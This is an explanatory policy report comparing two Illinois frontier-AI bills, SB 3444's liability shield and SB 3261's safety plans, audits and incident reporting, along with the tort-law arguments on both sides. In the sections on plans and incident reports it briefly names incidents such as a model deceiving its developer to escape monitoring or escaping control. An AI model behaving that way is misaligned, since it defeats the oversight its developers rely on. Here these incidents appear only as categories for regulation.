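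*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a commentary in nomadsvagabonds, criticized the 2025 letter as a request for a "safe harbor" from California's regulations, and said it was aimed at SB 53. People later used the same term for SB 3444's shield from lawsuits, which makes the difference between the two easy to miss.

California enacted SB 53 that September, and OpenAI "ultimately endorsed" it, according to Gizmodo. Before the Illinois bill, the company had also opposed one state safety law and asked for an easier way to comply with SB 53.

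### The April hearings

The Illinois Senate's subcommittee on AI and social media, which Cunningham chaired, took up SB 3444 at two online hearings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026) lists the bill for 1:30 p.m. on Thursday, April 9, and the Assembly's notice for the next day lists it for noon. Witnesses approved to appear remotely could testify over Zoom. *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* (Schweikert, 2026) describes these as subject-matter hearings on nearly 50 bills, and the notices list no bills for a vote.

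The notices do not name any witnesses. Cutinello (2026) reported in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* that Cunningham presented SB 3444 on Thursday, April 9. By Friday, Tolomia was describing testimony for the bill by OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer. OpenAI therefore most likely testified on April 9, but these records do not confirm the date or show whether Niedermeyer spoke or submitted a written statement.

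Niedermeyer argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting the technology reach the people and businesses of Illinois, "small and big".

A week later, an OpenAI spokesperson told Munis in a separate statement that the company strongly supported efforts to make AI safety protocols more transparent and better at reducing risk. The spokesperson cited its work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for breaking them, and said OpenAI would keep working with states until there was federal legislation and hoped their laws would inform a national framework. This is a favorable account of its record in California, where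 it had opposed SB 1047 outright and had asked the governor to accept other commitments in place of the state's requirements.

Other industry witnesses also asked for uniform rules. Jarrett Catlin of the technology trade group TechNet warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" and that some companies might stop operating there. Catlin asked for "clear incentives for responsible behavior" instead of a single compliance regime for everyone. SB 3444 fits that description well, since it offered developers a reward for publishing safety documents but did not require them to. Neither Cutinello nor Schweikert reported that TechNet endorsed the bill. Schweikert noted that the patchwork argument echoed President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

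Some senators wanted to expand AI companies' liability instead. Senator Sue Rezin's SB 3368 would have made companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information led to physical or financial harm. Senator Rachel Ventura's SB 2502 would have defined AI as a product, which might have helped injured people bring product liability claims, which courts were still debating. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told the subcommittee that treating AI as a product would be harmful because the technology keeps changing, and that liability for the ideas an AI system produces would violate the First Amendment.

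### Where the bill came from

Cutinello's report of the hearing describes SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI" in a passage about Cunningham's presentation, but does not present the phrase as a quotation. A month later, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quoted the phrase and attributed it to Cunningham, the bill's sponsor. Cunningham may well have said it at the hearing, and Cutinello may have repeated it as fact, but Transformer may also have taken the phrase from Cutinello's article.

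The bill's text supports the idea that OpenAI was behind at least part of it. Lehane had proposed the same EU and federal routes to California the summer before. The bill also had a clause that would have ended the Act once Congress passed overlapping rules, which suits a company that wanted federal law to take over. According to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), OpenAI also had a lobbyist in Springfield, the state capital, though so did Anthropic.

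None of this shows who wrote the sentence that created the liability shield. OpenAI may have drafted the whole bill, or it may have brought Cunningham a proposal on common standards and someone else added the shield. The first seems more likely because OpenAI's 2025 White House submission had already paired voluntary safety work with liability protection, but this is an inference.

### The case for the bill

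OpenAI's public case was brief, but its earlier letters add detail. A supporter could point out that SB 3444 dealt only with the most advanced models and the largest disasters, while the subcommittee was considering dozens of bills on subjects from chatbots for children to data centers. To get the liability shield in the ordinary way, a developer would have had to publish how it tested for such disasters and what it did to prevent them.

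The supporter would then object to inconsistent state rules. If 20 states each required a safety framework, with different definitions of a catastrophe and different deadlines for reporting an incident, a developer's safety staff would have to write 20 versions of much the same document, usually for the same model, and would have less time to test it. No state could check the most sensitive results anyway, because that takes people cleared to know how biological weapons work. It would be simpler for each state to accept the EU code or a federal testing agreement.

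Finally, a limit on liability would make it easier for a developer to give legitimate users access to its models. A microbiologist working on a vaccine may ask a model some of the same questions as a terrorist. If the developer earns $20 a month from the microbiologist but could owe billions for what the terrorist does, it may refuse to answer both, or not release the model. Radice mentioned access but did not connect it to liability, so that part of the argument is the supporter's, not OpenAI's.

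The argument about inconsistent rules is the least convincing of these reasons to pass SB 3444. The bill imposed no duties on developers that did not want the shield, so there was no Illinois duty for the EU code to replace. Developers would still have had to obey California's and New York's laws. Niedermeyer's warning was a better argument against other bills at the same hearings, such as Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3312, which would have required frontier developers to publish a framework and report incidents to a state emergency agency.

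The shield would also have made liability law less consistent across states, unless other states copied it. OpenAI may have hoped they would, since Lehane had urged California to create "a national model for states to follow".

The argument about access also has a gap, because the small businesses Radice mentioned would mostly be users of OpenAI's models, and the bill did not protect them. If a company in Peoria built a service on a frontier model and the service contributed to a disaster, victims who could not sue the developer would have had more reason to sue the company.

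### What OpenAI left unsaid about liability

The April statements from OpenAI that Tolomia and Munis reported are about transparency, serious risks, access and common rules, and do not mention the shield. In May, when OpenAI disowned the shield, Niedermeyer told the Senate that the company had been "silent on the provision" and that "some took it as an endorsement". By this account, as reported by Transformer, OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and offered a path toward emerging national standards.

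This is consistent with what the company said in April, and with the letter to Newsom, which asked for the same two routes without asking for immunity. But it is hard to support SB 3444 and have no view on the shield. The safety documents were conditions for getting the shield, and the EU and federal routes were other ways to get it. Without the shield, the bill would only have defined terms and described two documents that nobody had to publish. The Illinois General Assembly's synopsis of the bill begins with the shield, so a witness could hardly have overlooked it. If OpenAI wanted only the common standards, it could have said so in its April testimony.

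Critics judged OpenAI by what the bill would do. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that it went in "the opposite direction that we should be moving in". Weil had worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

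In 2024, OpenAI had opposed a bill under which careless developers could face lawsuits, and it was now supporting one that would block such lawsuits. The change was less abrupt because the company had already asked the White House for liability protections in March 2025, and Senator Lummis had said that OpenAI's president agreed with her on a federal immunity bill. But the White House submission was a general proposal that depended on Congress, while the Illinois bill was a specific measure that the state could have enacted within months.

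OpenAI was facing a growing number of lawsuits at the time. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told the subcommittee that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, testified that many of the early chatbot suits relied on common law, the rules judges developed in each state. Ramakrishnan said these suits would not be enough as AI became more powerful, but called them an essential basis for other laws.

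SB 3444 would not have stopped these suits, so they do not by themselves explain why OpenAI wanted the shield. A suicide falls far below the bill's threshold of 100 casualties. The bill also would not have stopped a suit that Transformer reported in May, in which the family of a school shooting victim alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman how to use his weapon and when to attack to cause the most casualties. Even if he had shot 100 people, the bill would not have applied, because a gun is not one of its listed weapons and a human carried out the attack. The suits may have made OpenAI more worried about liability in general, but its reported statements do not connect them to the bill.

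Wisor's other evidence was closer to the harms the shield covered. He said at least three leading developers had disclosed in their own safety evaluations that their models might meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. If such a weapon killed 100 people, SB 3444 could have protected a developer that had been careless but not reckless about its safeguards, although the developer's published warning would have helped the victims' families prove recklessness.

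## Anthropic's opposition and the alternative it backed, SB 3261

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in the week after the April hearings. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, told Munis that good transparency legislation had to ensure public safety and make AI companies accountable, "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It backed SB 3261, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and hire outside auditors every year. Fernandez suggested no amendments to SB 3444 in his statement, so Anthropic was in effect asking lawmakers to drop the shield and pass SB 3261.

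"All liability" was an exaggeration, because the bill made exceptions for reckless or intentional conduct and for smaller disasters. But Fernandez was right about the most important case, in which a careless developer's model helps a terrorist kill hundreds of people.

### Anthropic's record in California

Anthropic had proposed a way of linking safety plans to liability almost two years earlier, during the debate over California's SB 1047. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee that it would not support the bill without substantial amendments. The bill as drafted let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, which Anthropic considered premature because researchers were still working out which precautions were effective. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months writing a safety plan and still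 found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

Anthropic wanted the law to make developers publish a plan but let them choose its contents. Before a catastrophe, the state could have acted mainly against developers that failed to publish a plan, failed to carry it out, or lied about it. If a plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would have shared liability even if someone else had misused the model.

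Anthropic defended this by comparing AI models to laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not responsible, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that developers should have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuses and take reasonable steps against them. Victims' lawyers would give a similar answer to a developer that blamed everything on the terrorist.

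SB 3444 also linked liability to a published safety plan. A poor plan would have helped to protect the developer as long as it covered the listed topics, whereas under Anthropic's proposal it would have made the developer easier to hold liable.

California lawmakers adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the new version of the bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and did not ask him to sign it. In the letter, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted lawmakers to add stronger incentives, such as more liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules. Fernandez made the same argument more briefly in demanding accountability in 2026.

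In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED. The law fines developers that break their published commitments but creates no new liability for catastrophes, so Anthropic settled for less than Amodei's letter recommended. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates, and called it a foundation to build on. Like OpenAI, Anthropic preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but it said AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It therefore endorsed California's requirements, whereas OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept other commitments in their place.

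### Which companies and disasters SB 3261 covered

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed SB 3261 on February 3, the day before Senator Cunningham filed SB 3444. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) shows that seven senators, including Sue Rezin, a Republican, had co-sponsored the bill by the end of the month. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists four more co-sponsors by mid-April but no votes. Representative Daniel Didech sponsored a House version, HB 4705. Neither bill passed, but in May senators put much of the material on catastrophic risk into SB 315.

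The text of SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, uses these categories:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- A large frontier developer also has annual revenue of at least $500 million, including its affiliates.
- A large chatbot provider has annual revenue of at least $25 million, including its affiliates, and runs a chatbot that has at least a million monthly users and is likely to attract minors.

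Most of the bill's duties fall on large companies. A smaller frontier developer would have had to report serious incidents and allow employees to make legally protected disclosures. But the bill's penalties apply only to large frontier developers and large chatbot providers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would have faced no fine under it.

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Munis misstated the first figure as 50 or more. The harm must have one of the same three causes: help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

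The bill excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes lawful federal activity and does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

SB 3261's casualty threshold is about half that of SB 3444. The lower threshold meant more duties for developers under SB 3261, whereas lowering the threshold in SB 3444 would have given them more immunity.

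Some disasters fall outside both definitions, such as a deadly cyberattack in which hackers direct the model at every step. The victims could have sued under either bill, but SB 3261 would not have required the developer to plan for that kind of attack.

### Plans, reports and audits

SB 3261 would have required large frontier developers to publish, implement and comply with a "public safety and child protection plan". The plan would have had to describe in detail how the company judges whether a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, protects the model's weights from theft and uses outside assessors. It would also have had to cover risks from models the company uses internally, such as a model evading the company's oversight. SB 3444 required only a "high-level summary" on similar topics and omitted internal use.

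SB 3261 also bars a large frontier developer from using or releasing a model that would pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and the developer's plan must be good enough to prevent such a risk if it works. The bill does not define "unreasonable". A company might argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pathogen killing a thousand people was reasonable given the model's value to medicine, and a court would have to decide.

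In 2024, Anthropic wanted the state not to regulate the contents of safety plans and to act before a disaster mainly against missing or dishonest plans, except when a catastrophe was imminent. By supporting SB 3261, it accepted a bill that would have let the attorney general sue over a weak plan or a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. The shift is not a complete reversal, because Amodei wrote in 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies had better established practices.

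Frontier developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents included the theft of a model's weights, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test to escape monitoring, in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The state could therefore have learned of a problem before anyone died. Anthropic had requested the same 15-day deadline in California, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. Large frontier developers would also have had to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models at least every three months.

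The yearly audit was the main addition to the California model. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its plan, whether its redactions were reasonable, and whether its statements might be misleading. The auditor would also list any parts of the plan that were too unclear to check. A developer could still have promised only "appropriate internal testing", as it could under SB 3444, but the auditor would have been expected to flag the vague wording.

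The auditor would have checked whether a developer followed its plan, not whether the plan was good enough. If a developer promised to ask its model 20 questions about nerve agents before release, the auditor would confirm that it had asked all 20. Whether 20 were enough would be a matter for the attorney general, under the rule on unreasonable risk. This division of roles would have addressed one of Anthropic's concerns about SB 1047, which would have had auditors check compliance with the whole bill, including its language on reasonable care.

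The developer would choose and pay the auditor, and the bill requires only that the auditor be "reputable" and employ people with expertise in compliance and AI safety. It has no rule against hiring a firm that earns most of its income from the developer. The developer would not have to publish the audit report, but the attorney general could inspect it on request.

The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer and $50,000 for each violation by a large chatbot provider. Each figure is 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies a company for the category, but the leading developers earn far more than that minimum. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $7 billion, or $1 million about every 75 minutes. The bill also has no provision for a court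 order to stop a release. A company that expected a dangerous model to earn billions might therefore have released it and paid the fine, although it would still have risked lawsuits from victims.

### Harm to children

Press accounts differ most on what the bill would have done for children. The bill would have required developers to assess child safety risks, reduce them, publish a plan and a summary of the assessments, and report incidents. Its definition of a child safety risk covers chatbot behavior that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. Munis reported that developers "would be held liable" if a model caused any of these harms to a child, but the text contains no such rule.

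Suppose a 15-year-old dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. Under SB 3261, a large chatbot provider would have had to report the death within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it didn't, the state could have sought a fine of up to $50,000, or perhaps up to $1 million if the company was also a large frontier developer, as OpenAI is. The boy's parents would have received none of this money. They could still have sued for negligence or a defective product, but the bill would not have given them a new claim. If he had survived with severe emotional distress and no physical injury, the company would not have had to report anything.

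Edly-Allen filed a separate bill on the same day that did contain liability rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (2026), SB 3262, would have let people injured by a companion chatbot's negligent or defective design bring a product defect claim. Users injured because a company left out required safeguards, such as a protocol for responding to suicidal messages, could have sued for at least $5,000 per violation. Munis may have read the definition in SB 3261 as a similar rule. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, correctly lists SB 3261 as requiring a child safety plan and labels a different Illinois bill "product liability."

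The chatbot provisions also have a drafting problem. The bill defines a child safety risk as one that arises when a frontier developer's model is part of a chatbot that the same developer operates. A company that built a companion app on someone else's model could have qualified as a large chatbot provider and had to publish a plan. But on a literal reading, its app could not pose a child safety risk, so the company would have had nothing to assess in the plan and no incidents to report. This was probably a mistake, since a separate $25 million threshold for chatbot companies would make little sense if the rules reached only frontier developers.

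### The two bills side by side

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing | Mainly frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue and chatbot providers with at least $25 million |
| Size of disaster | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
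| Safety duties | None, but publishing two documents is the usual condition for the shield | Publish and follow a plan, report incidents, and do not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk |
| Verification | No audit; a developer can choose a federal testing agreement | Yearly outside audit of large frontier developers |
| Enforcement | No penalties | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or $50,000 for chatbot providers |
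| Victims' lawsuits | Blocks suits over critical harms unless the developer caused them recklessly or intentionally | No new claims and no new immunity |
| Children | No provisions | Large chatbot providers must publish child protection plans and report deaths and injuries |
| Compliance through other rules | EU code, federal testing agreement or another state's similar law | Federal rules or guidance, or another state's law, if the attorney general approves them as at least substantially equivalent |

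Both bills would have let a developer comply with Illinois law by following someone else's rules, which was OpenAI's main request to California in 2025. Under SB 3261, though, the attorney general would first have had to find those rules about as strong as the Illinois provisions they replaced. The developer would have had to follow the rules, not just sign an agreement, and doing so would not have protected it from victims' lawsuits.

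### What liability rule Anthropic has endorsed

Anthropic opposed the shield without committing itself to strict liability. The rule it proposed in July 2024 was based on fault, so a developer whose plan met best practices would have had a good defense. Anthropic presented the proposal as a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law. In a letter the next month, Amodei mentioned stronger liability as one option but did not specify a rule.

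In June 2026, two months after Fernandez's statement, Anthropic (2026) set out its position in more detail in a framework for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the federal government. Under the framework, federal law would leave ordinary state claims such as negligence in place, and obeying federal rules would not by itself give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". Anthropic was therefore opposing at the federal level the kind of bargain that SB 3444 offered in Illinois. The framework would subject developers to outside evaluations and fines that rise with revenue, but not to a new liability rule. It also sets out ways for a government agency to block dangerous models.

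In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a summary of a quite different kind of bill, based on strict liability. The bill would let victims sue frontier developers directly, including in class actions, and would stop companies from forcing them into arbitration. It would void contracts that make another business cover a developer's losses. It would add to negligence and product liability law without replacing either.

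Suppose a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen that kills 300 people, even though the developer had tested it thoroughly and used the best safeguards available. The developer would have to pay under strict liability for such harms, but probably not under ordinary negligence law or Anthropic's 2024 proposal. If the developer had been careless, it could be liable under any of these rules, but SB 3444 would have protected it.

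In Illinois, Anthropic was defending existing liability law, including its uncertainties about causation and whether a model is a product. SB 3261 would mostly have made developers more accountable to the state, but it might also have helped victims indirectly. Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a law meant to protect life or property as evidence of negligence, so a developer that broke its own plan would have been easier to sue. Lawyers for victims' families could also have asked for the audit reports, which the developer had to keep for five years.

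### Whether the rules favor large developers

James Hartmann, representing Anthropic, told a House hearing on HB 4705 in early May that companies building the most powerful systems had an obligation to do so safely, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). Zack Kahn of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, agreed that chatbots used by minors needed "meaningful protections". But he argued that a patchwork of state standards would not slow down Big Tech and would "kill the startups" trying to compete with it. TechNet's Jarrett Catlin had made a similar point to the Senate in April, saying that smaller companies could struggle to keep up with different state laws.

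Anthropic's own statements give this criticism some support. When it endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when the law requires one, and it benefits if its competitors have to spend money catching up. Anthropic was fairly open about this, arguing that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to compete, and that everyone should have to disclose the same things.

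Amodei answered the charge about startups in October 2025. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

This reply is convincing for the rules on catastrophic risk. SB 3261 used the same $500 million threshold, and a startup that built a service on Claude or adapted another company's model would not have been a frontier developer unless it had used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. The companies most likely to lose ground to Anthropic were large rivals with weaker safety practices. Getting those companies to improve was a main purpose of the bill, so this is hard to count as a flaw, even if Anthropic would have profited. The bill also required more of Anthropic than California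 already did, adding outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The reply is weaker for chatbots. A company with $30 million in revenue and a million users may well be a startup, and SB 3261 would have required it to publish a child protection plan, even if the drafting problem affected what the plan had to contain. The company would not have needed an audit, and writing one plan is unlikely to ruin a company of that size. But if 20 states each required a different plan, it would notice the cost much more than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

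## The argument over shielding developers from liability

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers currently. Strict product liability may also apply if courts decide that a model is a product. SB 3444 would therefore have taken away the one claim that victims of the disasters it covered could rely on, leaving them to prove recklessness or intent.

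### The scholars' objections

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low". Lior said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it does something highly dangerous. Lior was presumably referring to strict liability, which courts apply to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of someone whose dynamite blast hits a neighbor with rubble and someone whose pet tiger bites off a person's hand. Both have to pay even if they took reasonable precautions.

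Courts might not extend strict liability to AI. Ramakrishnan points out that they have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so a gun maker is not strictly liable for shootings. The latest *Restatement of Torts* also excludes activities in common usage, and powerful models are becoming common. Lior is therefore comparing SB 3444 with a rule that might not apply to an AI disaster. But the criticism still holds, because the bill would have set a lower standard than negligence, which applies to everyone from truck drivers to toy makers.

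Lior added that it would be very hard to prove that a company did something intentionally with AI. Victims could also have won by proving recklessness, but that too depends on what the managers knew. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) describes the "black box" problem, in which neither the user nor the programmer can see how an AI system reaches its decisions. This makes any claim based on fault harder to prove, especially a claim of recklessness, because a developer that does not understand its own model can truthfully say it did not know of the danger.

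Gabriel Weil, the Touro University law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because a developer would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for "a very weak requirement". That description is fair, since the bill required two documents and set no minimum standard for the safeguards in them. Charlie Bullock's remark about the "worst state AI bill of all time" is harder to assess because Transformer quoted it without his reasons. The best evidence for it would be the casualty threshold, which meant that a careless developer could owe less for a deadlier disaster.

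### What a shield does to the incentive to prevent disasters

Suppose a developer can spend $40 million on a monitoring system that cuts the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million. That reduction is larger than the system's cost, so society is better off if the developer buys it. Whether the developer does depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

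| | Expected cost to the developer with the system | Expected cost without it | Does it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must pay for the whole disaster, and can | $40 million + $50 million = $90 million | $100 million | Yes |
| A shield protects it | $40 million | $0 | No |
| It must pay for the whole disaster, but has only $1 billion | $40 million + $10 million = $50 million | $20 million | No |

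The table assumes strict liability. Negligence law gives a solvent company a stronger incentive to buy the system. Because the system costs less than the harm it prevents, a developer that refused it would be negligent and could expect to pay $100 million. A developer that bought it would pay only the $40 million, because it would have taken reasonable care and, if the courts judged correctly, would owe nothing for a disaster.

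SB 3444's exception for recklessness would have kept some incentive. If the managers worked out these figures and then turned the system down, the figures would be good evidence that they knowingly disregarded the risk. But a company that never made the estimate would probably have kept the liability shield.

Developers have reasons besides liability to be careful, including their reputations. But Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that the market protects customers much better than bystanders. If a model damages its users' files, they can switch to a competitor. People who die in an epidemic the model helped cause may never have used it, so the developer wouldn't lose their business. Most victims of the disasters that SB 3444 covered would probably be bystanders.

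A shield can also make developers less worried about their reputations, because lawsuits bring out facts. Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that bad publicity from litigation deters companies more than the damages do. The suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who used ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Nobody has proved this in court, but the plaintiffs had reason to look into it to show that OpenAI was careless. Under a shield, plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate ordinary carelessness, although they could still look for evidence of recklessness.

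### When the developer cannot pay

The last row of the table shows why liability alone also fails. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it doesn't have enough assets to pay what a court might order. A company with $1 billion loses the same $1 billion whether the disaster costs $5 billion or $500 billion. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves it only $10 million on average, so it will not spend $40 million on that reduction.

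The largest developers could probably pay for a $5 billion disaster. In May 2026 Transformer reported that Anthropic was set to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. The first row of the table applies to a company of that size, and a shield would remove an incentive that works. But if a pathogen killed a million people and courts awarded $5 million for each death, the total would be $5 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

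Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a company might go bankrupt. Suppose the developer with $1 billion can get the same reduction in risk from a system that costs $15 million. Under strict liability it would still refuse, because the system would save it only $10 million. Under negligence law it would buy the system, because doing so could free it from all liability, which is worth $20 million to it.

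The advantage is limited. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three sets of precautions against a $200 billion catastrophe. The basic set costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, the advanced set costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and the comprehensive set costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He says negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the two better sets. But with the basic set, the developer has a 1% chance of losing at most its $5 billion in assets in a lawsuit, an expected loss of no more than $50 million. It would not rationally spend another $190 million on the comprehensive set to avoid that loss, although doing so would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm.

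Liability can even make a troubled company more dangerous. A developer that has caused a disaster has little left to lose if the eventual judgment will bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan warns that it might "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

A defender of SB 3444 could use all this to argue that liability does little to prevent the worst disasters, so a shield against it would do the public little harm. That might justify a shield that began at hundreds of billions of dollars, but SB 3444's began far lower, and the leading developers could pay for many of the disasters it covered.

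### The case for limiting liability

OpenAI never publicly defended the shield, so the shield's supporters have to borrow arguments from other debates. One is that companies need predictable rules. A developer can check whether it has followed a published checklist, but it may not learn until years later whether a jury agrees that it took "reasonable care". Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, made a similar argument for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, warning that differing liability rules would slow innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply them consistently.

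Weil replied that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state. He also said that strict liability avoids a patchwork "entirely", because it requires a developer to pay for harm rather than follow particular rules. That is true only if every state adopts it. If Ohio had strict liability and Indiana did not, a developer would still owe different amounts for the same accident. But predictability is a weak argument for SB 3444, because the bill would have made Illinois an exception to the general rule and left courts to decide what "meaningful human intervention" meant.

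Another argument for shielding developers is that the losses are too large to insure. Insurers are already withdrawing from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that scholars who favor strict liability overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance. Without insurance, an accident caused by one careless mistake could ruin a developer.

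A shield does not reduce the loss, though. The families, their health insurers and the taxpayers would bear it, and they can do much less than the developer to prevent it. The shield would also make insurance less likely to develop. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California study of frontier models, warns that insurance probably will not work without liability. A company that victims cannot sue has little reason to insure against their claims.

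Juries also judge with hindsight. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, so even a careful company might lose. A developer might have 200 warnings about a model on file, of which 199 turn out to be harmless, but after a disaster the jury will hear mostly about the other one. Hospitals and carmakers face this problem too, and there are narrower remedies for it than a liability shield. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to screen negligence claims against developers closely and dismiss weak ones early. A legislature could also have juries presume that a developer was careful if it met a demanding standard, and let victims rebut the presumption. SB 3444 would have protected even developers whose carelessness was obvious without hindsight.

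Probably the best argument for some limit on liability is that a model can benefit many people besides its developer. Suppose a model's skill in biology leads to $10 billion in medical benefits, creates $2 billion in expected harm from weapons, and earns its developer $500 million. The public is $8 billion better off if the developer releases the model. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay for the harm would keep the model off the market, because it would expect to owe $2 billion in damages and earn only $500 million. Ramakrishnan makes this argument against strict liability in general terms, and says that even negligence law might discourage some useful releases.

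He does not conclude that developers should be immune. A court applying negligence law can find the release reasonable because of the medical benefits and still ask whether the developer took sensible precautions. If spending $50 million on screening users would have halved the expected harm, the developer should have spent it. A shielded developer would release the model but have no financial reason to pay for the screening, unless leaving it out was reckless.

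Supporters can also argue that a shield encourages developers to adopt safety standards. That depends on how demanding the standards are, and SB 3444's were not demanding. Existing law already offers a similar incentive. An article in Lawfare notes that regulations and industry standards can strongly influence courts' decisions about liability. A company lawyer can therefore tell management that meeting or exceeding best practice will help in court. SB 3444 would have made that advice much less persuasive for the disasters it covered.

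Ramakrishnan points out that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their models and publishing what they find, because the findings may become evidence against them. This is especially harmful in AI, where most of the people and information needed to study the risks are inside the companies. The problem could have made a better case for a shield, since a law could respond by protecting developers that made full disclosures. SB 3444 instead discouraged investigation, because a developer that looked harder for dangers was more likely to learn of a risk and lose the shield.

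### Liability limits in other industries

Congress has limited liability for several dangerous or socially valuable products, but it has usually required something substantial in return.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Utilities would not build reactors without protection from a catastrophic lawsuit, and private insurers at the time could offer only $60 million of cover per plant. Today the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The industry owes little beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider further relief for victims. After an accident the government classes as extraordinary, victims do not have to prove negligence. Because all the operators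 would pay for a major accident, they also have a reason to care about one another's safety.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents, which was then $560 million. It reasoned that a guaranteed fund was a fair substitute for suing a utility that might run out of money. SB 3444 offered no fund or other substitute. That might have been a legal problem in Illinois, where the state supreme court struck down legislative caps on damages in 1997 and 2010, although the bill would have barred certain suits rather than capped damages.

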